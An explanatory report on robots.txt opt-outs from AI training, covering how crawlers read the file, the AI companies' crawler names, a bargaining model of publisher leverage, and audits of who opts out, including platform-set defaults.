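# Robots.txt opt-outs from AI training: whether crawlers obey them and what bargaining power they give publishers

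## What is robots.txt, and how did it become a way to refuse AI training?

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website that specifies which paths on the site crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) may fetch. The convention behind it, the Robots Exclusion Protocol, dates from 1994 and for most of its history mattered mainly to search engines and website operators. Since 2023, many publishers have also used it to tell AI companies not to train models on their text. Such an opt-out, a machine-readable statement that AI companies should not use a site's content, is usually written as a Disallow rule.

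A crawler can ignore robots.txt and still download any page the server sends. An opt-out works only to the extent that AI companies comply with it, and they give something up when they do. There are now three years of evidence on whether they comply and whether publishers can turn a refusal into payment. Knowing how the file works helps in understanding that evidence, because Martijn Koster, the webmaster who proposed it, designed it for a different purpose.

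### How a crawler reads the file

A crawler should request /robots.txt before it fetches anything else on a host. The file covers only that host, so a file at example.com does not cover shop.example.com, and every subdomain needs its own (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*). The procedure for reading the file is an old convention that *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022) made a formal internet standard.

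Rules come in groups, each starting with one or more user-agent lines that give the names crawlers identify themselves by. Allow and Disallow lines follow, each giving a path. A crawler looks for the group with its own name, ignoring capitalization, and merges the groups if several have it. If no group names the crawler, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group, no rules apply to it.

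Here is a short file of the kind a news site might publish:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot is Google's search crawler, and GPTBot collects text for training OpenAI's models. The path /drafts/budget.html matches both of Googlebot's rules, "Allow: /" and "Disallow: /drafts/". The longer match takes precedence, so Googlebot should skip the page. Googlebot may fetch /news/budget.html, which matches only the Allow rule. It could fetch that page even without the Allow rule, because a path that matches no rule is open. If an Allow and a Disallow rule match equally well, the Allow rule should prevail. GPTBot's rule, "Disallow: /", matches every path, so the whole site is off limits to it except robots.txt itself.

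CCBot gathers pages for Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that many training datasets draw on. The file has no group for CCBot and no asterisk group, so CCBot may fetch everything, including the drafts that Googlebot must skip. The site's owner has refused OpenAI's training crawler, but the same text can still reach a training set through Common Crawl. The owner could prevent this by adding a group that disallows CCBot, or an asterisk group with "Disallow: /". The second option turns the file into an allowlist, which refuses every crawler except those the file names and allows. People sometimes overlook that a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group. If the owner added an asterisk group to protect another directory, Googlebot would not follow it.

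Crawlers may keep a copy of the file instead of requesting it each time, but under RFC 9309 they should not rely on that copy for more than 24 hours. A new rule can therefore take a day to have any effect, and OpenAI gives about the same delay for its search results. If the server answers a request for the file with an error in the 400 range, such as "404 Not Found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. Under the protocol, a site without a robots.txt file is therefore open to all crawlers. If the server itself fails, with an error in the 500 range, RFC 9309 requires the crawler to assume that the whole site is closed. After a long failure (for example, 30 days), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using its old copy.

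### From overloaded servers to AI training

Koster was working at Nexor, a British software company, when he proposed the file. His *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), published on The Web Robots Pages, lists the incidents that prompted it. Robots had swamped servers with rapid-fire requests, retrieved the same files repeatedly, wandered into endlessly deep trees of generated pages, and set off scripts with side effects, such as voting. The original format had User-agent and Disallow lines but no Allow line, and Koster warned that the arrangement was "not enforced by anybody". In *ANNOUNCE*, a message dated 3 July 1994, he reported that the operators of most active robots either used the file already or had promised to do so soon.

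Search engines then gave the convention an economic basis. Martin Thomson's *aipref update*, an account of current efforts to standardise AI preferences, describes how sites let search engines crawl their pages and search engines sent back readers, whose attention the sites could sell to advertisers. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) likewise attributes the file's standing to mutual benefit and the voluntary compliance of the major search companies, and adds that smaller or malicious bots often ignored it. Search engines also lost little by obeying, because the material Koster had in mind, such as duplicates and temporary files, was of little use to searchers.

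AI training upsets both halves of that arrangement. A publisher who refuses a training crawler is usually protecting its best text, which is also what the developer most wants. Allowing the crawler may not bring readers in return either. Thomson argues that a chatbot can answer the reader's question itself, so the site bears the cost of more crawling and gets fewer visits.

Google noted in *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) that the protocol had never become an official standard and that developers had interpreted it somewhat differently over 25 years. Google worked with Koster on a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. RFC 9309 followed in September 2022, with Koster and three Google employees listed as authors. It added error handling, the caching limit and a minimum file size that crawlers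 must be able to read.

The IETF standard did not make robots.txt binding. Its introduction describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization." Under the standard, sites that need to control access should use a real security measure, such as password authentication, because listing a path in a public file reveals its location to everyone. The IETF could not have made the rules compulsory because, as Chang and He point out, it has no legal authority and companies adopt its standards voluntarily. They also note that ChatGPT appeared in the same few months as the standard.

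Robots.txt became a way to refuse AI training when AI companies published new names that sites could block using the file's existing syntax. OpenAI published GPTBot on 7 August 2023, and Google added Google-Extended on 28 September, according to Rijo. Before that, a site that objected to training could block crawlers in general or CCBot, but it had no way to single out OpenAI's training crawler.

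### What the AI user agents do

The big AI companies now publish several names each, and the differences between them matter for everything a publisher might hope to achieve.

Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect text to train models. OpenAI states that a Disallow rule for GPTBot indicates that a site's content should not be used to train OpenAI's foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its products.

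Much like Googlebot, an AI search crawler builds an index, which an AI product uses to find and cite pages. OpenAI's is OAI-SearchBot, and a site that refuses it will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though a bare link to the site may still appear. OpenAI's settings for training and search are independent, so a publisher can refuse training and stay visible in ChatGPT's search. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* lists Claude-SearchBot as Anthropic's search crawler.

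User-triggered fetchers request a page in response to a user's question. When a person asks ChatGPT about an article, for example, a program named ChatGPT-User may fetch it. Google's documentation also distinguishes crawlers, which discover and scan sites automatically, from fetchers, which typically make a single request on a user's behalf. The argument for treating fetchers differently is that a person started the request, much as a person does with a browser. OpenAI now says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. Until December 2025, its documentation applied those rules to all three OpenAI programs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

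AI search crawlers and user-triggered fetchers are both used for grounding, which means retrieving current documents and using them to answer a question. A publisher that refuses only GPTBot has not refused grounding, so a chatbot may still summarise an article that the publisher withheld from training.

Google-Extended is a name that publishers can use in robots.txt, but no crawler fetches pages under it. Google's ordinary crawlers collect the page under their own names, and Google then uses the Google-Extended group in robots.txt to decide what it may do with the page. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the name covers training Google's Gemini models and grounding answers in the Gemini apps and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. It has no effect on Google Search. Publishers seem to have found this hard to follow. According to Google's *Changelog*, the company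 rewrote the description in April 2025 after their feedback, and gave the name its own page in November 2026 to explain what it covers.

### Fetching and use

A Disallow line contains only a path, so a publisher can use it to ask a crawler to stay out of /archive/ but not to specify how a company may use the pages there. Many publishers want to let a company index their archive for search but not train a model on it.

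Companies work around the gap by using a crawler's name to indicate its purpose, a convention Thomson explains. A company that crawls for three reasons therefore has to crawl three times under three names. The site's owner must then know every crawler and what each one is for. A new crawler gets only the default rules until somebody notices it. Strict defaults may block a new service the owner would have welcomed, while loose ones may allow a use the owner never considered.

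Even this link between name and purpose is weakening. OpenAI states that where a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use the results of one crawl for both purposes, and Google-Extended involves no separate crawl at all. Sharing a crawl spares servers some traffic, but it limits what an outsider can check. A site that refuses GPTBot can search its logs for that name, but a site that refuses Google-Extended will still see Googlebot and cannot tell from its logs whether a page later went into a Gemini training set. Thomson sees the same weakness in any signal about how a page may be used. A site might catch a crawler that fetches a page after a refusal, but it has nothing obvious to look for when a crawler misuses a page it was allowed to fetch.

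Robots.txt rules also apply to web addresses rather than to works, so a newspaper's Disallow rule does not cover a copy of its article that somebody pasted into a forum. In a position paper for a workshop on AI opt-outs, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears, and other people quote, repost and remix it. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the observation is correct.

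A site cannot fix this on its own by adding a line that states the purpose, because crawlers skip lines they do not recognise. The 1994 text told them to, and Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, confirms that Google's parser still does. A new kind of line therefore needs agreement first. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a draft standard, offered one. Its example file pairs "Allow: /" with "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", which allows crawlers to fetch every page but disallows AI training on the content. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* reports that this draft had lapsed by August 2026. The shared training opt-out that four large AI companies backed that October, described by Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, goes back to using a user-agent name.

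Part of the difficulty is that nobody has found a clear definition of the use to forbid. Thomson reports that sites most often ask for "search only", which would allow them to appear in search results but forbid training and all other automated processing. Search engines train and run models to rank pages, so applying that preference literally would damage the search rankings these sites want to appear in. Microsoft proposed restricting only what a system may display, not how it works internally. A site could then insist on verbatim excerpts with a link, but the preference would no longer distinguish training a model from other internal processing.

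The last limit is that a new robots.txt rule affects only future requests, because a crawler checks the file when it is about to fetch something. The rule doesn't apply to data the company already holds. ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler* noted at the launch that there was no way to remove data from existing models, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were built on data reaching to September 2021. The first publishers to refuse GPTBot did so almost two years after that date. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) explains that a refused page eventually drops out of a search index as the index refreshes, but a trained model keeps what it learned. A developer could filter its stored datasets against current opt-outs before training the next model, but RFC 9309 has no provision for this.

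### Why opt-outs make an imperfect natural experiment

Ideally, a researcher would measure the effect of an opt-out by adding a Disallow rule to a random half of a few thousand websites and comparing the two halves. Nobody can do that across the web's major publishers. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which some websites change and others do not, without a researcher deciding which. Websites have started refusing AI crawlers at different dates since 2023, so those that had not yet refused can serve as a comparison for those that had.

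In an invented example, GPTBot fetches 1,000 pages a day from each of two news sites. In March, the first site adds a Disallow rule. In April, GPTBot fetches 100 pages a day from that site and 1,300 from the other. The increase at the second site suggests that the first would also have had about 1,300 fetches a day without the rule, so the estimated effect is (100 − 1,000) − (1,300 − 1,000), or 1,200 fewer fetches a day. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Using only the first site's numbers would give an estimate of 900 fewer, because it would leave out the general increase in crawling. The method assumes that fetches from the two sites would have changed by the same amount if neither site had changed anything, which no data can fully confirm.

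That assumption is often doubtful for opt-outs, because sites choose whether and when to refuse. A publisher may add the rule in a week when crawlers are overloading its server. If the surge would have passed anyway, the drop in fetches makes crawlers look more obedient than they are. Another publisher may refuse because its readers are already leaving for chatbots. Its traffic keeps falling, and a careless comparison would make the refusal look like the cause. Sites also tend to take several measures at once. If a site edits robots.txt and sets its server to block the same crawlers that month, the fall in successful fetches reveals little about whether any crawler read the file.

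The comparison sites can also bias the estimate. If a crawler that skips one newspaper spends that time on its competitors, the opt-out raises the competitors' numbers, and the estimated effect is too large.

Researchers can match sites by size and subject, or check whether two groups followed similar trends before the rule appeared. Both steps help, but it helps most if the site did not choose the date its rule took effect. The launch of GPTBot partly meets this condition, because it gave every publisher the same new option on the same day, though each still decided whether to use it. A hosting company that turns on an opt-out for all its customers at once comes closer to meeting it.

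## When would refusing access give a publisher bargaining power?

Some publishers that opt out only want AI companies to leave their text alone. Others hope to be paid to lift the refusal. Whether a company would pay depends on what each side gets without a deal, which economists call its outside option. A publisher has leverage if it can get better terms by making the company worse off without a deal. The simple bargaining model below shows when a refusal does this. Its numbers are invented, so they don't measure what any real publisher's text is worth.

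### One publisher and one AI company

The model has five quantities, all in the same unit of money except q, which is a share:

- v is the content's value to the AI company beyond its substitutes, meaning what the company would lose if it had to use other sources instead.
- c is the publisher's loss from the AI use, for example because readers get their answer from a chatbot.
- t is the publisher's loss from blocking, such as visits that an AI product would have sent.
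- q is the share of the value that a refusal really withholds. It is 1 if the company cannot get the content at all and 0 if the refusal changes nothing.
- r is the legal and reputational cost to the company of taking the content anyway. The model assumes that r is below v, since otherwise the company would not bother to take it.

If the two sides agree on a price p, the company gets v − p and the publisher gets p − c. If they don't, the publisher blocks, and the company still obtains a share 1 − q of the content. The company then gets (1 − q)(v − r), and the publisher gets −(1 − q)c − t. Subtracting these no-deal payoffs from the deal payoffs gives each side's gain from a deal:

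```
Company:    (v − p) − (1 − q)(v − r)   =  qv + (1 − q)r − p
Publisher:  (p − c) + (1 − q)c + t     =  p − (qc − t)
```

The company would therefore pay at most qv + (1 − q)r, and the publisher would accept no less than qc − t. A deal is possible if the company's maximum is at least the publisher's minimum, or qv + (1 − q)r + t ≥ qc. If they split the gain equally, the price is halfway between the two:

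```
p = ½[qv + (1 − q)r + qc − t]
```

This equal split is a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing a joint gain. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models two sides who take turns making offers and want to settle because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because talks might break down. As that pressure to settle becomes very small, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, so the rule is a reasonable prediction under those conditions.

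The table uses c = 20, t = 10 and r = 10.

| v | q | Most the company would pay | Least the publisher would accept | Equal-split price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 28 | −6 | 11 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | No deal |

When v is 100 and the refusal is complete, the publisher gets 55, which more than covers its loss of 20. If the refusal withholds only a fifth of the value, the price falls to 11. The publisher is still better off than with no deal, but 9 worse off than if nobody had used its content for AI. With these numbers the price is 55q, so raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 would quadruple it. That is one reason for a publisher to add a server-level block, which stops its server from sending the page, instead of relying on robots.txt alone.

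In the last row, the publisher can withhold everything, but the content is worth only 5 to the company and the publisher would need at least 10. (r is larger than v, but this has no effect because the company cannot take anything.) The publisher blocks access, and the company goes without the content and pays nothing, so refusing protects the text but gives the publisher no bargaining power.

When q is 0, the price is ½(r − t). The value of the content doesn't affect the price, because the company can get all of the content with or without a deal. Only r gives the publisher leverage, and in the table t cancels it out. If a court ruling raised r to 60, the price would be 25, even though the publisher still couldn't keep the crawler from any of its pages. Legal risk matters most when the text leaks and not at all when q is 1, which is the opposite of how technical blocking works.

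The share q falls if a crawler ignores robots.txt or if copies exist on other sites. It is close to zero for an archive the company already holds, so most of the publisher's leverage must come from new material.

### Would the publisher really block?

The price of 11 in the second row rests on the questionable assumption that the publisher would keep blocking the crawler if talks failed. At q = 0.2, blocking saves the publisher 4 of its 20 in losses but costs it 10, which is why its minimum price in the table is negative. If talks failed, the publisher would do better to remove the block and let the crawler in for free. A company that understood this could refuse to pay and wait for the block to be removed.

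*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compared two ways of predicting bargaining outcomes in the laboratory: treating any outside option as the no-deal payoff, and a strategic analysis in which the option affects the deal only if a bargainer would take it. The strategic prediction did well in comparison. For a publisher, blocking is better than staying open without payment only if qc ≥ t. With c = 20 and t = 10, q must be at least 0.5.

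The size of t depends on whether the publisher refuses only training crawlers or AI search crawlers too. It is not always small. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that large publishers lost traffic when they blocked AI crawlers. A publisher might accept such a loss for a while if it expects a later payment to make up for it, but refusing gives it bargaining power only if the AI company believes the publisher will keep refusing.

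Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, works out which publishers would block if each made this comparison. In his model, an open publisher earns money from search visits but loses a fraction of them to an AI search engine. A closed publisher earns money from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, but pays a fixed cost for closing. Both kinds of income rise with the quality of the content, while the fixed cost does not.

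In Peyronnet's numerical example, the alternatives pay more per unit of quality once the AI engine keeps 40% of a page's value. Below 70%, the advantage is too small to cover the fixed cost, so no publisher closes. At 80%, the best quarter of publishers close, and at 100%, the best half do. The publishers who can credibly threaten to close are therefore those whose text the company would most want. But Peyronnet assumes that closing keeps the crawler out. If q were lower, a publisher would have to lose more to AI before closing was worthwhile.

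### Substitutes and joint refusal

An article can be excellent and still have a low v. A company that wants to report an election result needs only one reliable source, so if fifty newspapers carry the result, the company loses almost nothing when one of them refuses access.

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much news coverage overlaps. The study split articles about the war between the United States and Iran into separate facts and pieces of commentary, matched these across publishers, and then examined answers to 1,974 search queries about the war. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each news fact the answers cited. Only 27.2% of the cited facts and comments came from a single publisher.

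The overlap is hard to see from any one answer. Among the articles retrieved for a single query, 86.2% of the cited items seemed to have only one source. A publisher that finds its article cited may conclude that the answer depended on it, even though the AI company could easily have used a competitor's. Being first with a story doesn't help for long, because v depends on who else is reporting the fact now.

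Coverage of a war that every newsroom reports on probably overlaps about as much as news coverage can. A local court report or a specialist's product test may have no substitute, and Mobius and colleagues found less duplication in commentary than in news. Their results concern grounding rather than training. For training, Peyronnet cites evidence that opt-outs do little harm to a model's general knowledge but reduce its performance in specialised fields when major publishers refuse access. Both findings suggest that bargaining power belongs mainly to publishers whose material is hard to replace.

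Publishers with similar content could try to refuse together. Suppose newspapers A and B cover the same events. Having one is worth 95 to the company, and having both is worth 100. Each paper can withhold its text completely, and c and t are 20 and 10 per paper, as before. If only A refuses, the company loses just 5, so A gets no deal. If both refuse and negotiate as one, the company stands to lose 100, and the joint price is ½(100 + 40 − 20) = 60, or 30 each.

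The same logic appears in research on trade unions. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, modelled a firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers. In their model, the groups organise jointly if they can replace each other in production, because a strike by one group is weak when the other can keep the firm running. They organise separately if the firm needs both, because each group already has a strong threat if it can stop production alone.

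But joint refusal is hard to sustain. While A is blocking, B's text is worth 95 to the company, so B could sell alone for ½(95 + 20 − 10) = 52.5 instead of 30. The company would also prefer this, since it would keep 42.5 rather than 40. A's text would then be worth 5, and A would have no buyer for it.

A publisher may also prefer to allow crawling even without payment. If a chatbot can answer from a competitor's article, blocking the crawler doesn't bring the publisher's readers back. The publisher loses c whether or not it blocks, and blocking adds a further loss of t. The basic model leaves out this case because it uses the same q for the value withheld from the company and the harm avoided by the publisher. If A's block withholds all its text but prevents none of its losses, the price for v = 5 becomes ½(5 − 10), or −2.5. This negative price means that A would pay to be included, so in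 practice it would let the crawler in for free.

This creates a collective-action problem. Publishers might all do better if they all refused, but each has a reason to stay open and gain the citations and visits that the others give up. If 22 publishers carry a fact, refusal keeps it out of the answers only if all 22 refuse. Anyone can read a competitor's robots.txt file to check whether it is still refusing, but the competitor can easily delete the rule, and the file does not reveal a private licensing deal.

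Large media groups avoid some of this problem because they already negotiate for many titles at once. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that only the largest content owners can deal directly with AI companies, while independent journalists and community forums lack the leverage to do so. For smaller publishers, Peyronnet proposes a collective body built on the European Union's press publishers' right, which lets publishers authorise online uses of their work. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues more broadly for coalitions of people and organisations that produce information. It argues that AI companies would also benefit, because they would have better records of where their data comes from. Even if they would, the example above shows why a company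 might still prefer to buy from one member and leave the rest.

### Why clear rights might not be enough

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient agreement whoever holds the rights. For AI training, this suggests giving publishers a firm right to refuse and letting the market set the price. The usual objection is that bargaining is costly when a model draws on millions of websites.

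Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, starts from this objection and assumes that the two sides cannot negotiate at all. He finds that a rule like fair use, under which a court decides afterwards whether a use was acceptable, can do better for society than either full copyright or none. In an earlier version, he treated negotiation as feasible for small models but prohibitively expensive for large ones. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, are more hopeful and propose that AI agents negotiate for individual creators. They warn that such agents could also collude or fail to coordinate, so they want institutions to supervise the agents.

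Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, argue that the Coasean bargain would fail even if negotiation cost nothing. In their model, a single AI company sets the prices and creators choose how much effort to put into their work. Suppose that h units of effort by a highly original creator are worth h to the company and cost the creator h²/2. The total gain, h − h²/2, is largest at h = 1. If the company pays a price p for each unit, the creator chooses h = p, and the company earns h − h². The company earns the most by setting p = ½, which produces half the effort that would maximize the total gain.

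Creators whose work closely resembles everyone else's suffer less from this. In a large market made up entirely of such creators, effort approaches 79% of the level that would be best for society. Creators of original work fall further short of that level, and Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". The term doesn't mean that original work earns less than conventional work.

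The equal-split model favors publishers by assuming that both sides have equal bargaining power. If the publisher gets a share α of the joint gain instead of half, the price at v = 100 and q = 1 is 10 + 90α. A company that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer (α = 0) would pay only 10, even though the publisher can withhold everything, because a strong outside option sets the range of possible prices without guaranteeing the publisher a high price within it.

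Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays them according to their contributions. Like the model above, theirs uses Nash bargaining with outside options. But they assume that the intermediary is fully informed and that the company needs permission, so they do not address a refusal that the company can ignore.

Research on personal data also finds low prices, for a different reason. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that people who share their data also reveal information about others, who then have less reason to protect their own. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) finds that as the number of sources grows, each person's contribution shrinks and the gap between the data's value and its price widens. Dai and colleagues disagree about the cause for creative work. In their model, the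 buyer's market power produces the loss, and overlap between creators determines who bears it.

Leverage can also bring a publisher something other than a licence fee. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock photography site, that sells creators' work alongside images from an AI system trained on it. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to protect the weaker creator's sales, because otherwise she would leave and take her data with her. If it pays for data, it can keep her as a supplier while AI takes all her sales, and she earns more in total. The equivalent for a publisher would be an AI company sending it more readers to keep access, which would lower c instead of raising p. The comparison holds only if refusing access really withdraws the publisher's data, as leaving does in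 the model.

### Many buyers, repeated dealings and private information

The illustrative model has only one buyer. A real publisher can license the same article to several AI companies, and a company may pay more if its competitors already have access. But competition among buyers doesn't always help sellers. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not correct low data prices. In Peyronnet's model, an AI search engine that sends more visits to publishers bears the whole cost of doing so but shares the benefit with its competitors. In his numerical example, a single engine that plans for the long run keeps 54% of a page's value. With five engines, the share kept rises to 69%, not far below the 74% at which the open web can no longer renew itself.

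The model also treats the deal as a single event, but news companies publish every day, and an AI company that wants tomorrow's articles has some reason not to antagonise them. One-off payments weaken that incentive. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) describes a cycle in which poor records of where data came from weaken sellers' bargaining position and lead to lump-sum buy-outs. After a buy-out, the seller has little reason to keep better records. Peyronnet suggests a licence tied to new output, which would give both sides a reason to keep dealing with each other.

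Finally, both sides in the model know all five quantities. In practice a publisher rarely knows v, and this can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If the publisher believes that v is 100, it may insist on 55. If v is really 30, the company will refuse, although any price between 10 and 30 would have left both better off.

Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026), in *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, study a publisher in this position, which sees only whether a buyer accepts its price. They simulated sales of 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. On the articles they held back for testing, charging one price for every article earned $160, while a system that read the articles and priced different types separately earned $264. They also simulated the buyers, assuming that willingness to pay rose in proportion to past crawler visits. The result therefore shows how much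 a publisher could gain by learning what its buyers value, but not what AI companies would pay.

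## Who opts out, and who makes that choice?

Most large news publishers refuse at least one AI crawler, but few ordinary websites do. On 14 July 2026, the consultancy FT Strategies collected the robots.txt files of 70 major publishers and found that 57 closed their whole site to at least one AI crawler. In October, Lawenda crawled all the German domains that Common Crawl had recorded that summer. Only 0.70% of the sites that responded had opted out of AI training (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026).

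In many of the opt-outs that Lawenda counted, the company running the site's software added the line to robots.txt for its customers, without the site's owner choosing it. Those owners are unlikely to be using the opt-out to bargain for payment.

### How common opt-outs are

The first audits appeared within a year of GPTBot's launch. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism checked archived robots.txt files for the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48% of these sources refused OpenAI's crawlers. The share ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Only 24% refused Google-Extended, and nearly all of those refused OpenAI too. Newspapers and magazines refused OpenAI more often (57%) than broadcasters (48%) or outlets that began online (31%).

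Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, audited the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets drawn from Common Crawl. In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) came from sites that completely refused at least one of the crawlers in the audit. By April 2024, the share was between 5% and 7%, and for the largest sources it was between 20% and 33%. An obedient crawler would have to leave out these shares if it collected the same sites again.

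Refusals among the most popular sites soon levelled off, although Longpre and colleagues had forecast that refusals would keep rising. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. Refusals surged in late 2023, then rose more slowly. Among the very largest sites, the share refusing fell slightly at the end of the period, partly because some publishers lifted their refusals after licensing deals.

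In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined the million sites that Chrome users visited most. Over 14% of news and entertainment sites refused GPTBot, compared with 4.0% of shopping sites. Across the whole million, 4.0% refused even Googlebot, so some of the sites that refuse GPTBot probably refuse crawlers in general.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, studied only news sites. They found that the share of reputable sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60% by May 2025. By contrast, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, sampled companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator and found that 82.1% of their sites named no AI crawler. Mehri and colleagues sell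 measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but the result is plausible because young companies want people to find their websites.

| Sites | Date | What counts as refusing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 major publishers (FT Strategies) | July 2026 | At least one AI crawler, whole site | 81% |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 2025 | At least one of 63 AI user agents, whole site | 60.0% |
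| 2,000 largest sources in training datasets (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | At least one crawler in the audit, whole site | 26.5% |
| Random sources in the same datasets (Longpre and colleagues) | April 2024 | The same | 3.4% |
| 1,000 most visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Autumn 2025 | GPTBot, whole site | 25.2% |
| Million most visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Autumn 2025 | GPTBot, whole site | 10.6% |
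| 569 startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | At least one training crawler, on any of six common paths | 3.2% |
| Five national webs (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any AI opt-out | 0.70–3.82% |

Most of the variation comes from the kind of site and its size, but which outlets and refusals a study counts also matters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that 34.2% of news outlets refused GPTBot, far below the 60.0% in the table. Both teams took their outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news sources for accuracy and political slant. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti included outlets of every quality and counted only refusals of GPTBot, whereas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted reputable outlets that refused any AI crawler. When only refusals of GPTBot by reputable outlets are counted, the two studies' figures are close, at 55.4% and 52.5%.

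### Opt-outs that the owner did not write

Lawenda's study covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 had an opt-out. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs were lines in robots.txt. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues likewise found, in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, that robots.txt is still the dominant signal across about 4 million domains, despite newer files designed for AI.

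The Czech rate of 3.82% was more than five times the German one, although both countries apply the same European copyright directive. Most of the difference comes from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that writes its customers' robots.txt files. In late summer 2026, Shoptet began adding the line "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files, and in 23 of them the line had appeared between mid-August and mid-September. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would be 0.84%, and the Slovak rate would fall from 2.94% to 0.88%. A survey in July would probably have found less than a quarter as many Czech opt-outs.

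To find out who had written each opt-out, Lawenda compared the files with the templates that platforms use and looked for identical files on different sites. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries. Most of the rest were in files that seemed individual, but software had apparently generated many of these too. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences, such as the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of the sites had an opt-out file unlike any other.

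How often customers have an opt-out depends heavily on whether the platform turns it on for them:

| Platform | Setting | Sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3–67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32–2.09% |
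| Squarespace (website builder) | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

These platforms have different customers, so the default may not explain the whole gap. Shop owners on Shoptet had also had at most about two months to notice the new line, and some may still change it. But Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern across 1,182 websites of professional artists, who have a strong reason to object. Carbonmade, a portfolio host, refuses GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers, so every artist there had an opt-out. On Squarespace, where artists had to turn the setting on, only 17% had done so, though that is far above the 0.19% in Lawenda's data.

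Lawenda's starting lists also undercount opt-outs, because they come from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt and so rarely archives sites that refuse CCBot. To measure the undercount, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of Slovak domains. Among the 7,787 sites that responded, 4.30% had opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list therefore missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Nearly all the difference came from sites that refused CCBot.

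Who opts out also looks different in the random sample. Platform defaults produced 30% of its opt-outs, compared with 71% on the list, and individual files produced 47%. Shoptet's default line doesn't block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, while many owners who wrote stricter files drop off it. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but there is no random sample to check it against.

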